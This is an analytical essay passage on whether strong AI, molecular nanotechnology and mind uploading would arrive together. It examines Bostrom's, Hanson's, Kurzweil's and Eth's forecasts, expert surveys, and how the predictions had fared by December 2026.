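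Three days later Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal model in which machines that could replace workers might easily raise growth tenfold or more. Wages could then fall as fast as the price of computers. A tenfold rise in growth, from 3 to 30 per cent a year, would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 23 years to less than three. Even that change would take years, while Bostrom's uploads needed only hours. Hanson had been more cautious still in June, when he argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that historical trends pointed to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half, unless some technology greatly raised the return on investment.

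Hanson never examined the nanotech-uploading argument during the discussion. On 11 September he told the list that he had not answered it because Vinge had explicitly rejected it. Vinge replied five days later that he did not think he had written it off. Yudkowsky then called the argument a "least-case argument", meaning that the real future would be at least as dramatic.

Yudkowsky was defending his own scenario at the time, in which intelligent computers design ever faster computers. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky could not treat the scenario as a lower bound without first answering the criticism that it was too optimistic in other ways. The same objection applies to Bostrom's argument, because its assumptions about software are cautious, requiring no mind better than a human one, but its assumptions about the assembler, the scanning and the laboratory are optimistic.

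### Very fast insects

Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, doubted that better hardware would lead to better minds. He wrote that if programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and computers had a million times more memory and speed in forty years, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects". Getting further would require better design methods, which would have to come from either slow human engineers or some kind of automated evolution. He saw promise in genetic algorithms, but thought that many uses, such as spaceship controls or nuclear power plant software, would allow only slow or cautious trials.

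Vinge replied that powerful computing was plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence, so people had good reason to watch hardware trends in particular. But in his answer to More, he imagined a future in which Chislenko would be right because the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, and a million-fold improvement would add only six times that amount. Vinge offered this as what analysts might say in 2050 if no machine had ever matched a human mind, without claiming it was true.

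Chislenko's objection applies to Bostrom's guess that people with good enough hardware could create a mind from scratch within a few years, but not to uploading, which starts from a human mind. Uploading does, however, involve all the difficulties of scanning and modelling a brain.

Since 1998, neural networks have improved enormously as computing power has grown, which favours Bostrom's guess. But ordinary chip factories supplied that computing power, not molecular assemblers. If AI continues to lead, whether the three technologies arrive together will depend on the step from superintelligence to nanotechnology, which Bostrom covered in one sentence.

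### An invented timetable

The table uses invented dates to compare a short lag with a long one. Suppose that, without help from one another, strong AI would arrive in 2030, molecular nanotechnology in 2060 and uploading in 2080. Suppose also that strong AI does help, and that each technology brings about the next after a fixed lag. The second-to-last column gives the date of uploading if strong AI can bring it about directly, and the last column gives the date if uploading has to wait for nanotechnology.

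| Lag | Nanotechnology | Uploading, directly from AI | Uploading, by way of nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 2060 | 2080 | 2080 |
| 3 years | 2033 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 25 years | 2055 | 2055 | 2080 |

If strong AI arrives in 2030 and brings about the other two technologies within three years, all three arrive by 2033, and people could fairly call that one event. If it takes 25 years, someone born the year strong AI arrives would be an adult before seeing an assembler or an upload. In both cases, strong AI makes the other technologies arrive sooner than they otherwise would.

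Lags also add up when one technology depends on another, as uploading depends on assemblers in Bostrom's September message. If each of the two steps takes three years, the sequence takes six. If each takes 25 years, the sequence takes 50, and uploading arrives in 2080, the same year it would have arrived without help from the other technologies.

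## Kurzweil's timetable and how it has fared

Bostrom's two texts of 1998 gave almost no dates. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines for the blind before he became famous as a forecaster, gave dates for nearly everything. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it to grow out of three overlapping revolutions, known by the letters G, N and R:

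- Genetics: people learn to reprogram living cells.
- Nanotechnology: people rebuild objects, and eventually their own bodies and brains, molecule by molecule.
- Robotics: people create strong AI. Kurzweil kept the word "robotics" although he thought intelligence mattered far more than having a body.

In *Questions and Answers*, a guide to the book on its website, Kurzweil put the peak of the genetics revolution in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s, and the hardware and software for human-level intelligence would exist by the end of that decade. He set the Singularity itself for 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

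### Fifteen years from assembler to upload

The book's chapter on the three revolutions gives more exact dates. Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology, including assemblers, around 2025 and strong AI around 2029.

Like Drexler, Kurzweil thought that AI could help to design assemblers and that assemblers could build the computers for AI. He added that nanotechnology could also help with AI's software, because blood-cell-sized robots ("nanobots") could scan a working brain closely enough to show how it thinks. He concluded that each field would help the other advance, with nanotechnology a few years ahead.

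Uploading would take longer. In a lecture of July 2006, Kurzweil (2007) said that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will unfold in that order", with human-level AI in 2029 and uploading not until the 2040s. The book had been slightly more optimistic, putting the necessary computers and scanners in the early 2030s and calling the end of that decade a conservative date for successful uploading. Either way, about fifteen years would separate the first assembler from the first upload, whereas Bostrom's uploads needed a day to transform the world once they were running.

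Kurzweil gave two main reasons for the delay. First, an AI can count as human-level anywhere within a very wide range, which for music runs from a man whistling to Mozart, but an upload has to match one particular person. Second, he thought it unrealistic to copy a brain structure by structure without knowing how it works. Kurzweil (2007) explained that in some neurons the concentration of a chemical messenger matters, while in others it matters whether the messenger is near a certain channel in the cell's surface, so someone who doesn't know this won't know what to record.

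In the book, he added that neuroscientists could confirm their understanding only by building a simulation of human intelligence that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He also wrote that only nanobots inside the brain could capture enough detail for an upload. In his forecast, uploading therefore depended on both nanotechnology and a form of strong AI modelled on the brain, so a delay to either would delay uploading. Bostrom thought emulation required much less, and no deep theoretical breakthrough.

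Uploading also needed more computing power than AI. Kurzweil estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would reproduce what a brain does, but that uploading a particular person might take 10¹⁹. That thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he believed, hardware alone would put uploading about ten years behind AI.

He expected most people to add artificial thinking to their brains gradually rather than wait for a scan. Nanobots would begin adding it in the 2020s, and by the 2030s the artificial part would do most of the thinking. Such people would be easier to upload, since much of their thinking would already be software. This gradual route requires nanobots even earlier than the scan does.

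Kurzweil also expected sixteen years to pass between human-level AI and the Singularity. He argued that a hundred people picked from a shopping mall and told to improve human intelligence would not get far, even if they thought faster and remembered more. A hundred scientists and engineers would do better, and a million of them working at high speed would do better still, but machines would need time to acquire that level of skill in every field. So although he accepted the argument for runaway AI, he did not expect it to begin as soon as a machine matched an ordinary person.

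### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based all these dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, technology, like biological evolution, improves exponentially because people use the products of each stage to create the next. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it attracts more investment, so the growth rate rises too. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He estimated that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about a thousand in ten years and a million in twenty.

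Kurzweil answered the objection that nobody can predict inventions by comparing them to molecules in a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the gas as a whole very well.

So far this is a law about information technology. Kurzweil extended it by arguing that everything important would eventually become information technology. A genome is a kind of code, an assembler would build whatever its data described, and AI is software. If he was right, one exponential trend would drive all three revolutions, and they would arrive within a few decades of one another even if none of them helped the others. In the terms used earlier, he was proposing a common cause in addition to the direct links.

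The book contains an example of how he used the law. In a debate on molecular manufacturing, a Nobel laureate said that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, but that the rate doubled every decade, so the work would take 25 years. He seems to have counted in steps, with the first decade at twice the current rate, the second at four times and the next five years at eight times, which gives 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. If the rate instead starts at its current level and doubles smoothly every decade, the same work takes about thirty years.

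The starting point of Kurzweil's calculation is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. He took a guess about how long nanotechnology would take and shortened it by a rate drawn from the history of technology in general. The calculation did not take into account how research on assemblers was going.

Kurzweil offered some curves for nanotechnology, including the shrinking size of devices and the growing number of papers and patents, but these don't measure how close anyone is to building an assembler. Engineers can make a mechanical part a thousand times smaller by etching it out of silicon and still be unable to place a single atom where they want it. For computing, by contrast, he had a long record of how many calculations a dollar would buy, which is close to what a builder of AI wants to know.

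The neuroscientist David Linden made a similar objection about the brain. He accused Kurzweil of confusing collecting biological data with gaining biological insight, and thought the data might be growing exponentially while insight grew only linearly.

Genetics, the first of the three revolutions, has been a fair test of that objection. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil reports that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent, which is about fifteen halvings in the roughly eighteen years since the first book. Yet heart disease and cancer were still the world's leading causes of death at the end of the 2010s. Reading genes did become an information technology, but developing cures still took years of experiments and clinical trials.

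Even computing fell behind the 2005 forecast. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied the computing power a dollar buys by about 260,000. In the sequel, Kurzweil gives the actual figure as about 11,200 after inflation, or one doubling every sixteen months. Growth was still very fast, but the total increase was about a twenty-third of what he had predicted, and under the law, the doublings should have been getting faster. At the slower rate, the thousandfold gap between AI and uploading would take about thirteen years to close instead of ten.

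### Which dates moved

The sequel keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, and says the world is on schedule. It now places "maturing nanotechnology" in the 2030s. The Nautilus review *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that Kurzweil expects atom-by-atom construction around the 2030s, medical nanobots within a decade of that, and a thorough rebuilding of human bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s. In 2005 he had imagined people of the early 2030s living without hearts, lungs or stomachs because nanobots would do the work of those organs.

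The nearest equivalent for uploading is a prediction in *The Singularity is Nearer*, a set of reader's notes from Live Forever Club, that nanobots will enter a living person's brain in the early 2040s and copy the data behind its memories.

| Milestone | Forecast of 2005–06 | Forecast of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology defeats most major diseases | 2010s | Many cures within about a decade | Has not happened |
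| Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | 2030s | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 | Close, and by some standards here |
| Uploading | Late 2030s or 2040s | Early 2040s | Not yet due |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 | Not yet due |

Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology slipped by at least five years and perhaps fifteen, so AI now comes before nanotechnology, the reverse of the order he announced in his lecture. His dates for uploading and the Singularity hardly moved, although both depend on nanobots. In his account, the Singularity comes when nanotechnology connects people's brains to artificial neurons in the cloud. In 2005 he allowed twenty years between mature nanotechnology and that event, but in the sequel he allows only five to fifteen, without pointing to any faster way of doing the work.

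Two of the dates that stayed the same now refer to different things. In 2005 Kurzweil compared a machine that passes the Turing test to an average educated person. The sequel, according to a review in Business Standard, predicts that by 2029 AI will be better than all humans at every skill that any human has. JD Supra's *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* suggests that this higher standard explains why Kurzweil did not bring his date forward when others, such as Elon Musk, were predicting 2025 or 2026. The forecast for 2029 has therefore become bolder, because it now includes skills that he once expected machines to acquire only after that year.

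Kurzweil now predicts a smaller expansion of human intelligence than he once did. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that by the 2040s the artificial part of human intelligence would be billions of times more capable than the biological part. In the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

### The position in December 2026

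In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which reports how long a task the leading models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 publicly available models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR found that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figures are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, and succeeding half the time does not make a model reliable.

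Whether this amounts to strong AI depends on the standard. Leading systems write, program and answer questions better than the average educated person, so by the standard Kurzweil set in 2005, his forecast has probably come true three years early. Nobody has shown that one system can match the best people in every field, which is the standard he set in 2024. On present trends, his forecast looks reasonable by that standard too, though many experts thought it wild when he first made it in 1999.

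In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones looks back on Kurzweil's 2005 book after twenty years. He contrasts the huge progress in AI with the vision of manufacturing atom by atom, which "remains largely unrealised". The closest things to nanobots in medicine are particles that carry drugs to tumours, or that carried the genetic material in some of the covid vaccines. They assemble themselves, much as parts of a cell do, and nobody steers them through the bloodstream.

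Cheaper computing was supposed to keep the technologies roughly in step, but it did not. Computing became thousands of times cheaper for everybody, including chemists and neuroscientists. This helped AI most because an AI system is itself a computation, so the same money buys a larger system or longer training. A chemist who wants to build an assembler can simulate more molecules for the same money, but still has to make the assembler in a laboratory.

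Better methods also mattered a great deal in AI. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Kurzweil had expected something like this. Critics told him that hardware was improving but software was not, and he answered in his lecture with the example of chess. Deep Fritz, a program running on a few personal computers, examined as many positions per second as Deep Thought, a chess supercomputer of 1988, but was rated 400 points higher because it was much better at deciding which lines of play to ignore.

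### AI without assemblers or a scanned brain

Kurzweil linked AI directly to nanotechnology, which would provide its hardware, and to brain scanning, which would provide its software. He expected circuits built from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, to replace silicon chips. By the middle of the 2020s he also expected "effective models for all of the brain", which would give programmers new techniques for AI. Neither prediction came true, but AI advanced anyway.

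Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a brain would take about 300 years to do 10²⁶ operations. A large data center can do them within months.

AI reached its 2026 capabilities without the assemblers or the detailed brain scans, so neither was a prerequisite for AI at that level. They could still have sped up its development. If somebody had built assemblers in 2010, AI might have reached its present level years earlier, and nothing that has happened since 2005 rules this out.

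A defender of Kurzweil's links could also argue that AI has not quite reached the level he had in mind, and that getting there will need knowledge that only a brain scan can supply. That is possible, but programmers have got past many earlier supposed limits on AI with more computing, more data and better training methods. Kurzweil recounts that Tomaso Poggio, an MIT expert, said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe the content of an image was at least two decades away. Google presented one the following month.

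### Nanometre chips

Some people would say that nanotechnology did provide the hardware, because the chips that run AI have features only a few nanometres wide. Today's AI would indeed be impossible without very fine manufacturing, and some of the steps work at the scale of atoms. In atomic layer deposition, for instance, chip makers expose a wafer to one gas after another, and each cycle adds a film about one atom thick or less.

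But the gas coats the whole exposed surface at once, so chip makers still lack the control over single atoms that defines molecular nanotechnology. Kurzweil was writing about tabletop devices that would make almost any product from cheap raw materials.

If chip-making counted as nanotechnology, the link to AI would hold but Kurzweil's forecast would fail. Chip factories were already making features smaller than a hundred nanometres when his book appeared in 2005, so nanotechnology would have arrived some twenty years before AI reached its present level. It has not since led to nanobots or home factories. Ordinary chip manufacturing did, however, keep improving for much longer, and to a much finer scale, than people who were waiting for molecular computers expected.

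### What neural networks took from the brain

The similar reply about software is stronger. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and the idea of a neural network came from the brain. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers.

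Some designs draw more on neuroscience than this. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual part of cats' brains and found that many respond to edges at a particular angle. Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognising network on their findings in 1980, and the networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s have a similar layered structure.

This knowledge was decades old, however, and came from electrodes placed in single cells. Kurzweil writes in the sequel that researchers devised neural networks before anyone understood in detail how the brain's networks are organised. As a schoolboy in 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University, who showed him the Perceptron, a single-layer network that recognised printed letters. It worked well when Kurzweil covered part of a letter but badly when he changed the size or the typeface. Rosenblatt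 told him that feeding the output into further layers should solve the problem, but died in 1971 without having tried it.

Rosenblatt was right, but networks with many layers needed far more computing power and training data than anyone had at the time. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, rose about 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and he credits cheaper hardware with making these networks work. So for most of that period researchers already had the idea they needed from the brain, and a better brain scan would not have made up for the lack of computing power.

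Several later advances owed little to neuroscience. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do anything like it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from engineers at Google who wanted a better way to translate text. Early neuroscience helped AI, and was perhaps even necessary, but the detailed scanning and modelling that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s did not help.

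In Kurzweil's plan, a machine that passed the Turing test would be a working model of the human brain, so its success would show that neuroscientists knew which details an upload has to copy. A language model that passes the test does not show this, because nobody built it by copying a brain. Strong AI may therefore arrive on Kurzweil's schedule while most of the neuroscience he expected to be finished by then is still undone, which would make his uploading date harder to meet.

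## Hanson's forecast that uploaded minds come first

Kurzweil expected uploading to come last of his three technologies because he thought it would need both nanobots and a working theory of the brain. Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist, expected it to come before strong AI. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes a world in which copied minds do most of the work while nobody yet knows how to build strong AI from scratch. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) expands the idea into a book, using "em" for an emulated mind. If Hanson was right, uploading could arrive and change the world without either of the other two technologies.

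### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson suspected that AI is very hard. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, so designing its equal may be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever take on. Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper, and people might have machines as powerful as a brain long before they knew how to program intelligence into them.

Hanson compared uploading to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can do this without knowing how the program works. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small parts. Uploading requires knowing how each kind of cell responds to incoming signals and how those signals change its state, but not why billions of such cells, connected in a particular way, can do algebra.

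In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson listed three requirements for uploading: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a signal-processing model for every kind of brain cell. He expected all three to be good enough within roughly a century. Neither strong AI nor an assembler is on the list, so on his account they could only speed up uploading.

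In the 1994 article, Hanson treats molecular nanotechnology mainly as optional for uploading. He calculated that with Drexler's mechanical computers, an upload could have a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, with a brain fast enough to control limbs moving some 260 times as fast as a person's. The body would use 16 watts and glow in air. An upload on a bigger, slower computer could still write novels or do mathematics, Hanson's examples of early work for uploads.

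The physicist Richard Jones, reviewing the book on his blog Soft Machines, noted Hanson's deep scepticism about human-level AI but thought he was not sceptical enough about uploading. One computer can imitate another because engineers design chips in separate levels. A transistor acts as an on-off switch whatever its individual electrons are doing, so the imitation can ignore the electrons. Evolution did not design the brain this way, and Jones argued that a model of it may have to go down to the level of molecules. He added that an em has to keep learning, and since learning physically changes a brain, the model would also have to include those changes.

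Hanson gave a partial answer in 1994, arguing that brains are stable against small disturbances, so a "good enough" model of their parts should exist, though it might be hard to find. People do stay recognisably themselves through a fever or a few drinks. But this shows only that a simulation can get some details wrong and still work, and a modeller still has to discover which ones.

### An economy of copies

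Hanson thought uploads would matter so much because strong AI would not yet exist. Without it, software would make workers more productive but could not replace them, so human skill would stay scarce and valuable. Anyone who could copy a skilled person could then mass-produce that skill.

Hanson took the example of an uploaded contract lawyer, who might agree to being copied if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages. If a few lawyers thought like this, they would keep making copies until pay for contract law fell close to the lowest wage any of them would accept. Total wealth would rise, and people who owned shares could live well without working, but most people could no longer earn much.

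In the book, Hanson expected ems to displace people in most jobs within perhaps a century, after which the world economy might double every few weeks. The growth figure is based on past jumps in growth. According to Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the economy grew steadily within the foraging, farming and industrial ages, and each new age made it grow more than a hundred times faster. Another such jump would cut the doubling time from about fifteen years to about a month. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and they give no particular reason to expect ems to cause it.

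Hanson wrote in 1994 that the age of em would end when somebody built affordable human-level AI or learned to redesign minds substantially. He thought it might last a long time, "at least subjectively". That qualification matters because a long gap between uploading and strong AI for ems could be a short one by the ordinary calendar. If ems thought a thousand times faster than people and needed 2,000 years of their own time to create AI from scratch, strong AI would follow uploading by two calendar years.

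### How much warning there would be

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also divides emulation into scanning, turning the scans into a model, and running the model. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on part of the book, he pointed out that how much warning people would get depends on the order in which these abilities mature.

Suppose, for example, that computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and that running one em at human speed would cost $100 million a year when the scanners and cell models are ready. Hardly any employer would want one at that price. The price would fall to about $100,000 after ten doublings, which would give everybody twenty years to see ems coming.

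Suppose the cell models come last, twenty years after the scanners are ready and the computers are cheap enough. On the day a laboratory completes the final model, an em will cost no more than a well-paid employee. There might be little warning, because a simulation with nearly correct cells may be much less useful than a person. Hanson expected early uploads to go mad or attempt suicide if details such as the hormonal control of emotion were wrong.

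If scanning is the last technology to be ready, people could at least measure how much brain tissue the best machines scan in a year and estimate when they will be able to scan a whole brain. But the change could still be abrupt once it began, since cheap computers would already be available to run huge numbers of copies of the first person scanned.

A comment in the reading group's discussion compares emulation to opening a vault where an advanced civilisation had locked its nanotechnology. People could improve their lock-picking for years without getting any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened. Emulation would arrive just as suddenly, because people would be taking a finished design from nature.

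Hanson concluded that governments should not try to delay uploading. Computers would get cheaper during the delay, so the first uploads would be faster and easier to copy, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. He noted that delay would probably have the opposite effect on assemblers. Ordinary manufacturing would keep improving, so assemblers would be less of a leap, unless engineers had used the time to design products for them.

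### What emulation research might produce first

Hanson's ordering requires people to understand brain cells well enough to copy them but not well enough to build AI. Bostrom doubted that their knowledge would stop at that point. He wrote in The Conversation in 2014 that emulation projects would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted, roughly human mind.

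Neuromorphic AI needs only some of the brain's working principles. Bostrom thought programmers already knew several: the brain is a neural network, it learns through reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He thought they might need only a few more.

If Bostrom was right, money spent on uploading would speed up AI, and uploads would arrive after it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would be quite bad, because it would advance AI without delivering an emulation.

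A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AI forward by only about a day. Neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI, and emulation research is a small part of neuroscience. The estimate is rough, but a field with fewer than 500 researchers seems unlikely to do much to speed up one that receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Emulation research probably does bring AI forward, as Bostrom said, but it would have mattered more if AI had stalled and needed new ideas from brain research.

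### Eth's three routes to human-level AI

Some parts of emulation research should help AI more than others, though Bostrom doesn't distinguish between them in his argument. A rule for how cells learn might be useful to any AI programmer, but a map of one woman's synapses mostly records what she learned. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) asked which kinds of research favour which kind of AI, and gave one of the few explicit accounts of how all three technologies affect one another.

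Daniel Eth, then in Yale's applied physics department, compared AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation:

| Route | What it directly requires | How nanotechnology helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI from scratch | Computing hardware, AI research | Better chips |
| Neuromorphic AI | Computing hardware, neuroscience | Better chips; probes useful but probably not essential |
| Whole brain emulation | Computing hardware, neuroscience, nanoscale neural probes | Better chips; probes probably essential |

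Some of the influences are circular. Like Kurzweil, Eth looked to nanotechnology for materials to replace silicon in chips. Better chips and AI software would then help researchers simulate materials at the nanoscale and help neuroscientists model the brain.

The probes are the most distinctive part of Eth's argument. Many of these tiny devices would work at once inside a living brain, recording activity in detail finer than a single cell. He argued that emulation needs them because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. He counted about 10 common chemical messengers and some 200 less common substances that adjust how neurons interact. An electron microscope can show the structure of a dead brain but not its activity. MRI can image a living brain but misses fine detail, and electrodes that measure single cells cannot follow a large circuit.

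Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a way around this in 2008. Automated microscopes would scan slices of preserved brain, and laboratory experiments on living neurons would show how each type behaves. Eth was "very doubtful" that this would capture enough, partly because cells can behave differently outside the body. He had strong evidence that the brain is complicated, but less evidence that no combination of cruder methods would be enough, which he would need to show that the probes are a prerequisite.

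Even if he was right, the probes are a long way from molecular nanotechnology. An engineer might build one by ordinary chip-making or chemistry, without an assembler. In Eth's account, uploading therefore probably requires a very good instrument, which could exist before atom-by-atom manufacturing does.

Eth wanted emulation to come first because he thought an em would inherit human compassion, making this the safest route. Bostrom had considered neuromorphic AI more dangerous than either emulation or AI from scratch, so Eth needed to show that the probes would not produce neuromorphic AI instead. He argued that emulation and neuromorphic AI would probably arrive at about the same time because they draw on much the same science, while AI from scratch might arrive much earlier or much later than both.

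If neuromorphic AI would otherwise arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2063, probes that brought them forward by five and ten years respectively would move neuromorphic AI to 2055 and emulation to 2053. Neuromorphic AI could then no longer come first, whenever AI from scratch arrived. With a wider gap between the original dates or a smaller boost to emulation, probes could make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. Eth gave no dates and didn't estimate the gap or the boost, so his argument identifies what to measure but doesn't establish which technology would come first.

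### What experts expected in 2025

Emulation was a minority choice among AI researchers even when Bostrom was writing. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches were likely to contribute most to human-level AI and allowed several answers. Whole brain emulation was picked by 46 per cent of respondents at conferences on general AI, but by none of the respondents among the hundred most-cited AI authors.

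For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people a related question in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a human.

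One question asked how likely it was that each kind of system could have experiences in principle. Another asked people to divide 100 per cent among the possible first digital minds, including the possibility that there would never be one. The median answers were:

| Kind of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
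| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind, ever | – | 20% |

Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely to be possible, but far less likely than machine learning to arrive first. They explained that machine learning systems already exist and attract most of the money, while large brain simulation projects, including Europe's Human Brain Project, had fallen short of their goals. They thought engineers knew very little about building neuromorphic systems. Several considerations also suggested that AI could lead to uploading, since it might speed up work on both emulation and neuromorphic machines.

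In Hanson's economy, an em matters for the work it can do, whether or not it feels anything, so these numbers are only indirectly relevant to his question. A language model might do every job in an office without counting as a digital mind in the survey, while most respondents would consider an emulation that did those jobs a good candidate for experience. The 15 per cent therefore probably overstates how likely they thought emulation was to be the first human-level AI.

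A separate question on timing supports this reading. The median respondent gave only a 27.5 per cent chance that any digital mind would come before AI that matches people at almost all economically valuable tasks. One participant said that people had expected the opposite order before large language models appeared, and wondered whether the reversal was justified. Caviola and Saad warned that their sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously.

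### Hanson's ordering after language models

Hanson based his doubts about AI partly on an informal poll. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in their fields how far those fields had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total, so an emulation built within one century would arrive well before human-level AI.

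In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away. Later, when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, he still guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. That gave emulation a much narrower lead than it would have if AI needed centuries of slow progress.

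AI has since overtaken emulation by a wide margin. Leading systems do many kinds of skilled work as well as professionals, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. According to the 2026 memo, emulation is unlikely to come before strong AI, and everyone who has thought about the matter seems to agree. A very large shift of money towards brain scanning could narrow the gap, but there is little sign of one.

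Hanson was right that people could produce intelligence without a theory of it, but wrong to expect that only copying a brain would allow this. Neural networks learn to translate sentences and prove theorems through training, often on enormous amounts of human-written text. Engineers do not write out the rules for these tasks, and they still understand only part of how the trained networks work. Training avoided the design problem that made Hanson pessimistic about AI, and it needed no scanner or cell models.

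In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson defended his scenario on different grounds. He called it "pretty crazy" to assume that one team would suddenly invent an AI able to do everything, because progress in computer science has rarely come in such large steps. If AI improves piece by piece, some jobs should remain for ems whenever they appear, and he thought his book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10 per cent of the world's income.

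This defence gives up the claim that uploads must come first, and it depends on ems being better or cheaper than AI at something. The memo estimates that the first ems would each need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips to run at human speed, which would make them too expensive for most jobs. But much of Hanson's economics applies without ems. A company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as it has chips for, and those copies compete for work much as his contract lawyers do.

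## Nanotechnology on its own path: building carbon structures atom by atom

Hanson thought people could upload minds without assemblers, and AI has reached its present level without them. Molecular nanotechnology has had equally little help from AI or mind uploading. For decades after Drexler's 1986 book, it consisted mainly of designs, computer simulations and arguments about whether it could work. In 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, reported building small carbon structures on silicon by mechanosynthesis, two atoms at a time.

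### A factory that fits on a desk

Drexler's 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. It describes a factory small enough for a desk, rather than the swarms of self-copying robots that popular accounts of nanotechnology usually featured. Inside the factory, computers would control huge numbers of molecular machines. The smallest would press reactive molecules together to make tiny parts. Conveyors would carry these to larger arms, which would join them into bigger parts, until the factory had finished something a person could pick up, possibly another factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, also credits Drexler with plans for a single small assembler that would copy itself.

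Chemists usually mix vast numbers of molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. They get the product they want because some parts of a molecule react more readily than others. Drexler wanted machines to hold the molecules so that only the chosen atoms would meet. He expected each machine to carry out about a million reactions per second, as reliably as a computer chip switches. The machines would be fast because they would be small. If one arm is a million times shorter than another and its tip moves at the same speed, it can make a million times as many strokes per second.

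### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, took up nanotechnology after reading Drexler's first book. But he came to think that assemblers were impossible. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he called the two main obstacles "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that to place one atom correctly, a robot would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take several fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into so small a space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that clings to a finger firmly enough to travel with it may not come off in the right place. Four years later, in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he said Drexler's robots would never arrive.

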